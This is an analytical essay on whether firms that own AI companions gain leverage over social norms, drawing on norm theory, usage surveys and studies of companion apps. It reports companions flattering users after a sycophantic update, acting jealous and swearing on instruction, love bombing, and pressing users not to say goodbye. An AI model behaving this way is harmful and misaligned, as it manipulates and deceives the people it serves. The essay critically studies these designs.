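# Whether Company-Owned AI Companions and Personas Give Firms Leverage over Social Norms

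## Social norms, synthetic peers and the argument in five premises

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person treats as a friend, partner or confidant. The company that owns the chatbot decides how warm it is, how quickly it answers and how often it disagrees. According to one argument, this gives companies leverage over social norms, because users come to expect the same behavior from other people.

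In a hypothetical case, a woman talks to an AI companion most evenings. It answers within seconds at any hour, lets her talk about her manager as often as she likes, and never suggests that the manager may have had a point. After some months, she texts an old friend about the manager, gets a reply the next afternoon, and finds the delay rude, though she would not have noticed it a year earlier.

The woman is invented, but real users report experiences like the first half of her story. One respondent to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of American adults, called AI "endlessly patient and always polite" and likened it to what people would be if they were happier and less flawed. One in five of the users surveyed said their AI was at times more reliable than friends or family. The argument depends on the second half, where the friend starts to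 look rude, and that is much harder to document.

### What a social norm is

A social norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they believe that others in their group follow it and think it should be followed. This definition comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains her account in terms of two beliefs. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough of the group conforms in a certain type of situation. A normative expectation is the belief that enough of the group expects one to conform and may punish those who don't. People who hold both beliefs prefer to conform, and may stop if they lose either one. How many others count as "enough" differs from person to person.

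The relevant group is the reference group, the people whose conduct and approval someone looks to when judging what is normal. For the woman with the slow friend, it is probably her circle of friends and others her age. Psychologists call the two beliefs descriptive and injunctive norms. A descriptive norm is what people believe others in their group do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe others approve or disapprove of. The two can differ, as when everyone in an office sees colleagues answering email on Sundays but believes that most of them disapprove of it.

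Much regular behaviour comes from habit, taste or moral conviction rather than social norms. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit, because people do it whatever they think their neighbours do. Liking quick answers is a taste. A moral conviction differs from a social norm because it does not depend on what other people do. Bicchieri (2014) illustrates this in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* with the excuses people accept. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but few would accept "my fellow soldiers did it too" from someone who had killed prisoners.

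The woman may therefore have changed without any norm changing. She may have got used to instant answers, come to like them, or even decided that friends ought to answer within the hour. That last view is still only her own opinion, and Bicchieri reports that people's own opinions about what one ought to do often fail to predict how they act. Their beliefs about what the group thinks predict it better, though those beliefs can be badly wrong. In a 1972 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

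One user's private change could reach the group through a sense of entitlement and the complaints that follow. Bicchieri describes an ingrained tendency to conclude that whatever is usual must also be right, so someone who gets instant answers every evening may come to feel entitled to them. If she reproaches a friend for replying slowly, the friend learns that slow replies draw complaints, and may start to reply faster and to expect the same from others. With enough such reproaches, replying quickly changes from a matter of convenience into a rule. In Bicchieri's book *Norms in the Wild*, a custom may harden into a social norm, and a norm may also relax into a custom, as with white wedding dresses.

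Bicchieri also uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, which helps explain why some shifts last and others fade. One example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two friends each like being listened to but find listening tiresome. Each would most like to be heard without listening, then for both to listen, then for neither to listen, and would least like to listen without being heard. Each does better by not listening, whatever the other does, so neither listens, although both would prefer that both did.

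A norm of listening changes the ranking. A person who believes that friends listen, and that they expect her to listen too, now ranks mutual listening first, mutual neglect second, neglecting a friend who listens third, and listening to a friend who neglects her last. Her best response is now to do whatever her friend does. This creates two stable outcomes, one where everybody follows the norm and one where nobody does, and a group's outcome depends on what its members expect of each other. A change in expectations can therefore move a group from one outcome to the other without reaching everyone, but a change that stops short of the tipping point may have no lasting effect.

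### Synthetic peers and how many people have them

A synthetic peer is an AI character that a user treats as a friend, partner or fellow member of a group, not as a tool. The definition depends on how the user treats the AI, so the same ChatGPT account can be a tool for calculations at one time and a synthetic peer at another.

Company-owned AI companions and personas take three main forms. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, exist mainly to offer an ongoing relationship with an AI character. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, become companions when people use them that way, which seems to be more common among adults. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 83 percent of the users it surveyed had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8 percent had used Character.AI. The third form is the persona that posts in a public feed, where readers come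 across it among human accounts.

The difference between private companions and public personas matters for norms. A private companion shows its user how one very attentive partner behaves, but gives her no information about other people. If she mistakes a persona in her feed for another person, its behavior looks like evidence of what others do and approve of.

Usage figures for AI companions vary greatly with what the pollster counts. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Of these, 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once, 52 percent used one at least a few times a month, and 13 percent used one daily. Before answering, the teenagers read a definition that described AI companions as like digital friends or characters they could text or talk with at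 any time. The definition included ChatGPT or Claude when used as companions, but excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. Chatting about one's interests counted as use, as did role-playing with a character from a favourite game.

Only a third of the teenagers used the companions for social interaction or relationships of any kind, including conversation practice. Nine percent used or saw one as a friend or best friend, and 8 percent had romantic or flirtatious exchanges. Later the same year, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked teenagers about specific uses of chatbots rather than a broad category of "companions". Sixteen percent had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

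The figure most often given for adults is 27 percent. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), an announcement dated 2 September, describes 27 percent of American adults who use the internet as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. The actual test was looser than that. The pollsters, who did their interviews in May 2026, counted anyone who used a language model at least occasionally and had, in the past six months, used AI for one or more of seven purposes:

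- amusement or entertainment
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- advice on personal matters
- company when lonely
- discussing feelings
- role-playing situations they might face
- romantic chat

Someone who had asked ChatGPT for a limerick could be counted. Entertainment was the most common of the seven purposes, at 66 percent of those counted, compared with 20 percent for loneliness and 9 percent for romantic chat.

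Twenty percent of 27 percent means that a little over 5 percent of online adults turned to AI when lonely. That is close to the results of a February survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), in which 4 percent of all American adults had ever used a chatbot for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. Young adults use chatbots for companionship more than older adults do, though the gap is smaller than one might guess. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts companionship use at 7 percent for ages 18 to 29 and 1 percent for those 65 and over.

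Wording affects the answers about friendship too. When asked directly, 31 percent of Elon's companion users said they considered AI a friend. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser 2026), which contains the survey's tables, also reports a question that offered "just a tool" as an answer. Forty-five percent chose it, and only 17 percent said AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Based on these results, 4 to 8 percent of American adults probably have a synthetic peer in the full sense. Among teenagers, the share could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third, depending on how much casual chat is counted. These estimates exclude personas in public feeds, because readers who mistake such an account for a person cannot report having encountered a persona.

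### The argument

The argument from these facts to a conclusion about corporate power has five premises.

1. Control: a company sets how many synthetic peers behave.
2. Optimisation: the company selects that behaviour for engagement, approval and retention, that is, for how much people use the product, how highly they rate it and whether they come back.
3. Standing: users take synthetic peers as models to follow, or as evidence of what is normal.
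4. Carry-over: users apply to people the expectations and habits they formed with the machine.
5. Persistence: the changes in individuals add up to a shared norm, and rivals, users and the law do not undo it.

If all five premises hold, companies have leverage over social norms, meaning they can move a norm in a direction they choose by changing something they control. Companions would then be one channel of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them.

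Premises 2 to 4 on their own establish only influence, which is weaker than leverage. Suppose firms select for retention, companions that answer instantly and rarely object retain the most users, and those users grow impatient with their friends. Expectations of friendship would change, but nobody need have intended the change, and perhaps nobody could have steered it in a different direction. Text messaging plausibly changed how soon people expect a reply without any phone maker choosing how soon that should be.

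Leverage requires premise 1 because the direction of the change must depend on a setting the company can alter. It requires premise 5 because a change that disappears when users get bored, or when a rival's product behaves differently, affects some habits but not the norm. A company that met both conditions would be in an unusual position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, notes that a social norm, unlike a law, has no simple way to be changed on purpose.

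Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension. The harder a company has to compete for its users' time, the less freedom it has to make its companions behave in any way other than the one that best keeps users engaged. Such a company may have a great deal of influence on norms but very little control over their direction. The case for leverage would be strongest for a company that can give up some engagement for another goal, or one whose users hardly notice the setting in question.

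Premise 3 combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that users take a companion as a model, meaning that they copy it or measure their friends against it. Axios' *AI companions* (2025) quotes a worry of this sort from Pilyoung Kim, who directs the Center for Brain, AI and Child. Kim said that when a chatbot claims to understand a child better than a brother does, children and teenagers get the impression that it is better than a human relationship. The second claim is that users take a companion as evidence of what is normal, meaning that they revise their beliefs about what other people do and approve of. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm consists of those beliefs. A user could do the first without the second. She would then demand more of her friends although the norms of friendship had not changed, at least until her demands began to change what her friends expected.

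The main sceptical reply is that people keep separate norms for machines and can enjoy a chatbot's patience without demanding it of a friend, just as they can enjoy a cash machine's long hours without expecting a bank clerk to work them. On this view, a synthetic peer never joins the reference group, so its behaviour has no bearing on what friends do or approve of.

Much of the survey evidence fits the reply. Robb and Mann found that 67 percent of teenagers thought conversations with AI companions were less satisfying than those with real friends. When Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked children aged 9 to 17 whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 5 percent chose a chatbot, 32 percent a friend and 56 percent a trusted adult. A long-running claim in psychology, that computers are social actors (CASA), counts against the reply. It holds that people automatically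 apply human social rules to machines that give social cues. The surveys cannot show which is right, because they measure whom people prefer and not what people have come to expect. The woman with the slow friend, for example, would very likely say that she prefers her friend to the chatbot even though she is annoyed about the text.

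## What control over many copies of a peer gives a company

The first premise, that companies control their companions, is clearly true in one sense, because the company that runs a companion can change it without asking anyone. But novelists, advertisers and social media companies also control things that affect how people treat one another, and few people would say a novelist has leverage over social norms. Whether companion companies have more influence than a novelist depends on what counts as leverage and on what a company gains by controlling millions of copies of a peer at once.

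### Leverage, persuasion and intent

Persuasion changes what a person thinks by giving her reasons or appealing to her feelings. A companion would be trying to persuade its user if it argued that friends ought to answer within the hour. But it may also change what she expects without making an argument, by answering within seconds every evening. Advertising is mostly persuasion on behalf of a product, and the audience usually recognises it as such. Feed curation, the ranking of posts by a social media company, is closer to what companions do, because it affects which conduct people see and so what they think is common. But a company that ranks posts can only choose among what people have posted, while the owner of a companion produces the conduct itself.

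Any of these methods would give a company leverage if it reliably moved a norm in the direction the company chose. Whether the company has to intend the effect is a harder question. Bertrand Russell defined power in 1938 as the production of intended effects. The social theorist Steven Lukes took a wider view in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the powerful may win open disputes, keep an issue from coming up for decision, or shape what people want so that they never have a complaint to raise. Companions fit the last of these, since a user who has come to find slow replies rude will blame her friend, not the company. Lukes did not think that anyone had to plan such an effect, and he later described power as a capacity that its holder may never use.

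In his 1974 book, Lukes also tied power to harm, so a critic who used his definition would have to say what users' real interests are. A company that could make its users more patient with their friends would still have leverage, because leverage doesn't require harm.

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, prices and architecture, which in software means code. A companion company sets its own code and prices, but it does not set norms. Lessig pointed out that one constraint can be used to change another, as when a government funds a campaign to make smoking less acceptable. The argument about companions is that a company can use code to change norms in a similar way, but the control premise does not show this without the other four premises.

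A novelist can have a great deal of influence over social norms but very little leverage. Suppose she writes a bestseller about two friends who tell each other hard truths, and readers come to admire bluntness. She chose that direction, but she cannot revise the book once readers have it, and a novel in praise of tact might have sold very few copies.

Suppose a messaging company adds a mark that shows when someone has read a message, in order to reassure senders. A few years later, people think it rude to read a message and not answer. The company changed manners by accident, so it had influence but not leverage. Once it notices the connection, it may gain leverage, but only if removing the mark would relax the norm. By then people may expect prompt answers even without the mark.

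The last company knows that it could make its users more or less patient with other people, but never tries. It still has leverage, because leverage is an ability. Its restraint matters morally, but the next chief executive or owner could use that ability. The claim that a company has this leverage is hard to test, because an unused ability has no effects to measure. The best evidence would come from companies that changed a companion for reasons other than influencing norms, provided someone measured what users then expected of people.

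At least one company has been aware of this possibility. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, who then led model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote that relying on "infinitely patient and positive" systems for listening and comfort could change what people expect of each other. Jang also thought that how alive a model feels depends a lot on the company's training choices. These remarks are not evidence that expectations have changed, but they would make it harder for OpenAI to call such a change accidental.

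### One update, every copy

Human peers change at different times and for different reasons. Suppose each of a person's five closest friends has a 10 percent chance of adopting a new expectation this year, independently of the others. The chance that all five adopt it is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If she instead has five synthetic peers that run on the same model, and the company has a 10 percent chance of making the change, the chance that all five change together is one in ten.

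Real friends don't change independently, because they talk to each other and watch the same programmes, so the chance of all five changing is much higher than one in 100,000. But across a whole country, the changes people make for their own reasons partly cancel out, while a change a company makes for everyone does not. Broadcasters have long been able to reach everyone at once, but a companion company can do so from the position of a friend, who answers each person individually and remembers what they said.

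In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it sycophantic, so that it agreed with and flattered users more than they deserved. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and counted five major updates to the model since its launch the previous May. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written rules, OpenAI attributed the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's own rules discouraged sycophancy. The episode is good evidence that a company can change a very large number of synthetic peers at once, and change them back, but also that it may not get the behaviour it wanted.

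The copies differ because users give their companions instructions and build up histories with them. On Character.AI, users create characters and publish them for others, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company controls the underlying model, so an update changes both a gruff pirate and a gentle therapist, but they were different before the update and may change by different amounts.

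### The instruments

A company can change a companion's behavior most thoroughly by training the model. It collects examples of good answers, or ratings of answers, and adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Training affects every conversation, but it is slow and can have side effects, as the April update showed. Changing the system prompt is quicker. This is text that the company places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and adding one sentence to it can make a companion brisker or more affectionate the same day.

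Memory and pricing get less attention, though both affect what a user gets used to. A companion that asks on Tuesday how Monday's meeting went sets a standard of attentiveness that few friends meet. The company uses pricing to decide who gets that attentiveness and how much, for example by limiting free users' messages or reserving long memory for subscribers.

Some companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers can direct their own applications within them, and users can direct the model within what developers allow.

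OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, before the rewrite, distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Nobody outside the company can override a hard rule, such as a ban on help with building a bomb. A default is how the model behaves when nobody has asked for anything else. Under the March rules, the model could adapt its tone to what it inferred a user liked, but only an explicit instruction could override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity.

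A company's leverage over norms would most likely come from defaults, because users who never change the settings all get the same ones. OpenAI wrote that "the defaults of a model are powerful" when it consulted over 1,000 people around the world about the Spec.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October version retired most of OpenAI's detailed guidance on style, and the model's style will now adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI also added a default that the model should follow relevant social norms. Taken at face value, both changes reduce the company's leverage, because users set the tone and the model follows norms that already exist. But where groups disagree about manners, someone has to decide which norms are relevant, and a model that adapts to each user's taste may drift toward whatever users find most pleasant.

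People can also disagree about what counts as style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that the retired material included the sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he did not consider matters of style. He still judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A published standard lets outsiders compare versions and object, as he did. If a company publishes nothing, users have to infer changes from how their companions behave.

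In the March document, OpenAI also committed to avoiding some kinds of steering. It said it would aim to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. It also promised never to use system messages in its own products to deliberately compromise objectivity. These commitments constrain the company if it keeps to them, but it can amend them. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.

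A company controls the text of its specification more fully than it controls the model. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and the March document gives reasons. Training may lag behind the latest wording or conflict with it, and it cannot cover every situation that users will bring. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Leverage depends on how the model actually behaves, so the control premise holds well for broad settings, such as whether a companion will engage in romance, but less well for fine ones, such as exactly how often it should disagree.

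### How many synthetic peers it would take

Even perfect control over companions would not fully determine how far a norm moves, because people respond to each other as well as to the machine. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a simple model of how people respond to each other. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must do something before she does it too. At that point, she begins to gain more than she loses by joining in.

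One of Granovetter's examples has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. If the behaviour is complaining about slow replies, the person with threshold 0 complains regardless of what others do. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are complaining. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would complain, even though the group's average threshold would be almost the same.

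This makes it harder for a company to steer a group, because the result can depend on small differences that the company cannot see. But synthetic peers could also fill the gap. Suppose everyone in the second group has a companion that complains about slow replies, and people count it as one more person. As soon as the first human complains, everyone can see two complainers. The two people with thresholds of 2 join in, and the complaints spread to the whole group. If people don't count their companions, the companions have no effect.

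Experiments have found tipping points among real people, though in a much simpler setting. For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members paired at random saw a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced a committed minority of confederates, who kept using a different name whatever the others did.

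When the minority made up less than 25 percent of the group, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. When it made up 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the group adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues did not expect the 25 percent figure to be universal. In their model, the tipping point falls when people remember fewer past interactions. The convention they tested, a name for a face, also has no moral weight, and the participants had only money at stake. People may be more reluctant to give up their ideas about what friends owe each other, although the researchers' simulations suggested that some bias toward the old convention would raise the tipping point only slightly.

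Companions also differ from the confederates, who looked like everyone else in the group and interacted with all of them. A companion usually interacts only with its user, so it cannot penalise the user's friends for keeping to the old norm. Personas in a public feed are more like the confederates, and the paper mentions that organisations and governments are increasingly able to use confederates online.

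The effect of synthetic peers depends heavily on whether people count them at all, as an example shows. Suppose a person has 20 human contacts, 2 of whom show a new expectation, such as a reply within the hour. She also has 5 synthetic peers, and all 5 show it because they received the same update. Let *w* be the weight she gives a synthetic peer, relative to a human, when judging what is normal. The share of her contacts she perceives as holding the expectation is then (2 + 5*w*) / (20 + 5*w*). The table also gives the result if 4 of the 20 humans show it.

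| Weight of a synthetic peer (*w*) | 2 of 20 humans show it | 4 of 20 humans show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 36% |

If she adopts the expectation once a quarter of her contacts seem to hold it, the five synthetic peers lead her to adopt it only when *w* reaches 0.8. These figures are not estimates, because the numbers of contacts are invented, the 25 percent is only an illustration, and finding *w* would take experiments with artificial group members. Centola and colleagues also measured the confederates' share of a whole group, not the share that one person perceives among her own contacts.

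If 2 of the 20 humans show the new expectation, the synthetic peers have to add up to 4 full humans, for example 4 that count fully or 20 that count a fifth each. A single companion would then bring the share to only 14 percent, even if the user counts it as fully human. If 4 of the 20 humans show the expectation, five synthetic peers are enough at a weight of about 0.27 each. A company could therefore tip a change that is already under way more easily than it could start one. It could also slow a change down, because if 5 of the 20 humans showed the new expectation and the five synthetic peers did not, the share would fall from 25 to 20 percent at full weight.

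### When the owner changes the companion

The companion app Replika shows how suddenly an owner can use its control. In early 2023 its owner, Luka, changed the terms of a great many intimate relationships twice in two months, and users could only protest. In early February Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. Within days, users in Italy and other countries found that their companions would no longer take part in erotic roleplay, which had been a selling point of the paid version. In late March Luka restored it for people who had signed up before 1 February.

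Users of general chatbots describe something similar. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in close relationships with AI, mostly on ChatGPT, after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The researchers analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum on AI partners, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found platform changes, such as new models and safety restrictions, more disruptive than public opinion, their social circles or the norms of their online communities. Survey respondents ranked the AI company third among influences on the relationship, after themselves and the companion but ahead of their online community and their friends and family.

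The Reddit data fit this account. A third of the discussion concerned model changes or ways of coping with them. The forum's tone had been slowly improving until GPT-5 arrived, then slowly worsened. Some people described the restrictions as censorship of their companion, and one felt they "changed his way of talking and the whole dynamic". A few preferred the new model, including one who was glad the companion was no longer "mindlessly sycophantic".

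These are small samples of unusually attached people, and the researchers collected their data within months of an unpopular update. It is also not very surprising that someone minds a change in her partner more than the disapproval of strangers. The study does support the control premise, since the company changed these relationships in a way that nobody else could. But its control was incomplete, because participants rewrote their instructions, kept documents describing the companion's character, and moved companions to other companies' models. Not all influence came from the company's choices, either. One participant credited a companion with a decision to leave a religion, and nothing suggests that anyone at the company intended that.

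A company's control over its companions can also pass to someone else. The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and held an auction on 1 December. It announced the results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the brand, website, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part was $24.7 million and that there were 21 million user accounts.

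Few of those users had probably heard of the buyer, Smirks and Pangs. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that it was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the app. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, and named the investment firm Octave Advisors only after the judge made disclosure a condition.

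State attorneys general intervened from the start. On 14 October a coalition of them told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). That month 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the draft contract the company filed in November. By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District, and it asked the court to change the terms of the auction. According to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), the attorneys general argued that the company was breaking a promise to its users, and the chats for sale included those of 2.1 million minors.

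Character.AI replied that this was not a sale of data to a data buyer. Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories would move with the platform so that those users could continue without interruption, and accounts of users under 18 would not move. The court still had to approve both deals, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

The states concentrated on data and safety, which existing law protects, but the buyer would also get the models and could then change how the characters behave toward people who already confide in them. The states' October notice put the app's monthly users at more than 20 million, so the winning bid comes to about $1.60 per user. Lawsuits and investigations no doubt lowered the price, but such a low bid is little sign that bidders expected to make a fortune by steering social norms. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy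 standards, but it could keep that promise and still make the characters more flattering, more patient or more quarrelsome.

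## Relationship behaviours built into companion apps

Companion apps are a natural place to test the second premise, that companies select behaviour for engagement, approval and retention, because products from very different companies behave alike. They answer at any hour, message users first, confide in them early, remember small details, claim to need them, act jealous, resist goodbyes and charge extra for intimacy. Each of these behaviours could plausibly earn a company money, but it is harder to tell where they come from. Their origin matters for leverage because a company can delete a sentence from its own prompt far more easily than it can remove a behaviour its model learned from romantic fiction.

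Much of the evidence about what users encounter comes from one small study. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also kept a diary with excerpts from their chats. Together they had used 14 products, including Replika, Character.AI, ChatGPT and Claude. Some had already posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share, so the study shows that a behaviour occurs but not how often.

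### Always there, and first to write

Constant availability takes almost no design, since software can run at all hours and the company only has to pay for the computing. But companions also talk about being available. One participant asked her Replika whether she would die alone with her cats. It answered that she would meet plenty of people and added, "you have me". She said that from then on it seemed more like a person than a tool. When she logged in again several years after their goodbye, it wrote that it had missed her. The relevant commercial measure is retention, because a user who has stopped using the app can always come back.

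Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count this lack of a natural ending as a harm in itself. They identify 18 traits and discuss four in detail, linking each of the four to possible causes and effects, though they acknowledge that these links are mostly hypotheses. For this trait, they quote a Replika user who could not work out how the companion would manage if the user could no longer write to it.

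Sending unprompted messages takes more design than being available. A language model produces text only when a program calls it, so the company has to build a feature that makes the companion write first. The purpose is to bring users back to the app. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who used Character.AI, got phone notifications while visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with a person and not with the companion.

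Nearly all the companions in the study ended each reply with a question, which is the usual way to prolong a conversation. There is direct evidence that one company, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, intended this effect. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for its characters, one of which told the model to keep the human engaged with follow-up questions. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported that Musk had championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend conversing with the chatbot. Ending every reply with a question is an obvious way to increase that time.

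Companies other than xAI also use this technique. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) includes conversation prolongation among 37 manipulative design patterns that could apply to chatbots, including general assistants. In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Luria compared the follow-up to the endless scroll of a social media feed.

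### Getting close quickly

People usually become close by taking turns confiding a little at a time. Companions often skip this gradual process. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants received something like a marriage proposal at an imaginary playground. Another, who is autistic, had a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have had the same trouble with its family. He thought the $40 he paid was worth it. A complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, cited by Knox and colleagues, accuses Replika of "love bombing" new users, or overwhelming them with declarations of love and need.

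Early closeness presumably helps an app keep new users, who can leave most easily. This closeness may come from a prompt, from training or from the user's own choice of character. A prompt is the likely source for xAI's companion Ani. A blog's copy of Ani's instructions, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, includes a line about revealing layers of its personality and life story over the course of conversations. Nobody has independently confirmed that line, though the copy's passages on jealousy match text that The Washington Post verified.

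Companion apps remember users by saving notes from earlier chats and adding the relevant ones to the model's input before it answers. One participant's companion would suddenly bring up a small thing she had mentioned days before, which made her feel that it cared. Memory helps retain users by creating this feeling, and also because a rival's companion would have to start with no knowledge of them. Of all the behaviours, remembering most resembles what a good friend does, and it would be odd to object to it in itself.

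### Need and jealousy

Many companions claim to need their users, which can make them harder to stop using. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved it and said it did not believe her when she swore that she did. When a man told his companion he was tired of studying, it said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. In Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, a reporter reopened the app after a break, and Ani remarked on how slowly time moves when the user is away.

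A companion that says it needs the user gives them a reason to return other than their own enjoyment. There is some experimental evidence that such appeals work. Knox and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which people left a small robot on more often when it objected fearfully to being switched off than when it did not object.

Ani is also the clearest case of a company deliberately writing jealousy into a relationship. xAI released the character, an anime-style young woman, in July 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that contained Ani's instructions. The model was to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and to shout expletives when jealous.

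In *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Conger interviewed a man called Carlos, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. When he told it that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations, it swore at him and expressed jealousy. He later deleted his chat history. Carlos could not change this behaviour by asking, but the model was following its instructions, and xAI could have changed the behaviour for every user by deleting a few sentences from them.

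His reaction also suggests that jealousy is a risky way to keep customers, since it may work on people who feel responsible for the companion but drive others away.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

The best measurements are of how companions respond when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say that it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a new conversation, and coded the replies by hand.

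Across five of the six apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were emotionally manipulative. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59 percent, followed by Talkie at 57, Replika at 31, Character.AI at 26.5 and Chai at 13.5. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

In a separate analysis of three other sets of conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found that only 12 to 23 percent of conversations contained a goodbye. If users of the five apps say goodbye as often, between one in 23 and one in 12 of their conversations would contain a manipulative farewell. The share would be higher for heavy users, because goodbyes were much more common in long conversations.

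To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

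| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Wish to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
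| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tested tactics kept people in the chat longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times in messages sent, is relative to a very low baseline, since most people who got a neutral farewell left. Even the best tactic kept people for less than an extra minute and a half. It did not require much of a relationship, since it worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one.

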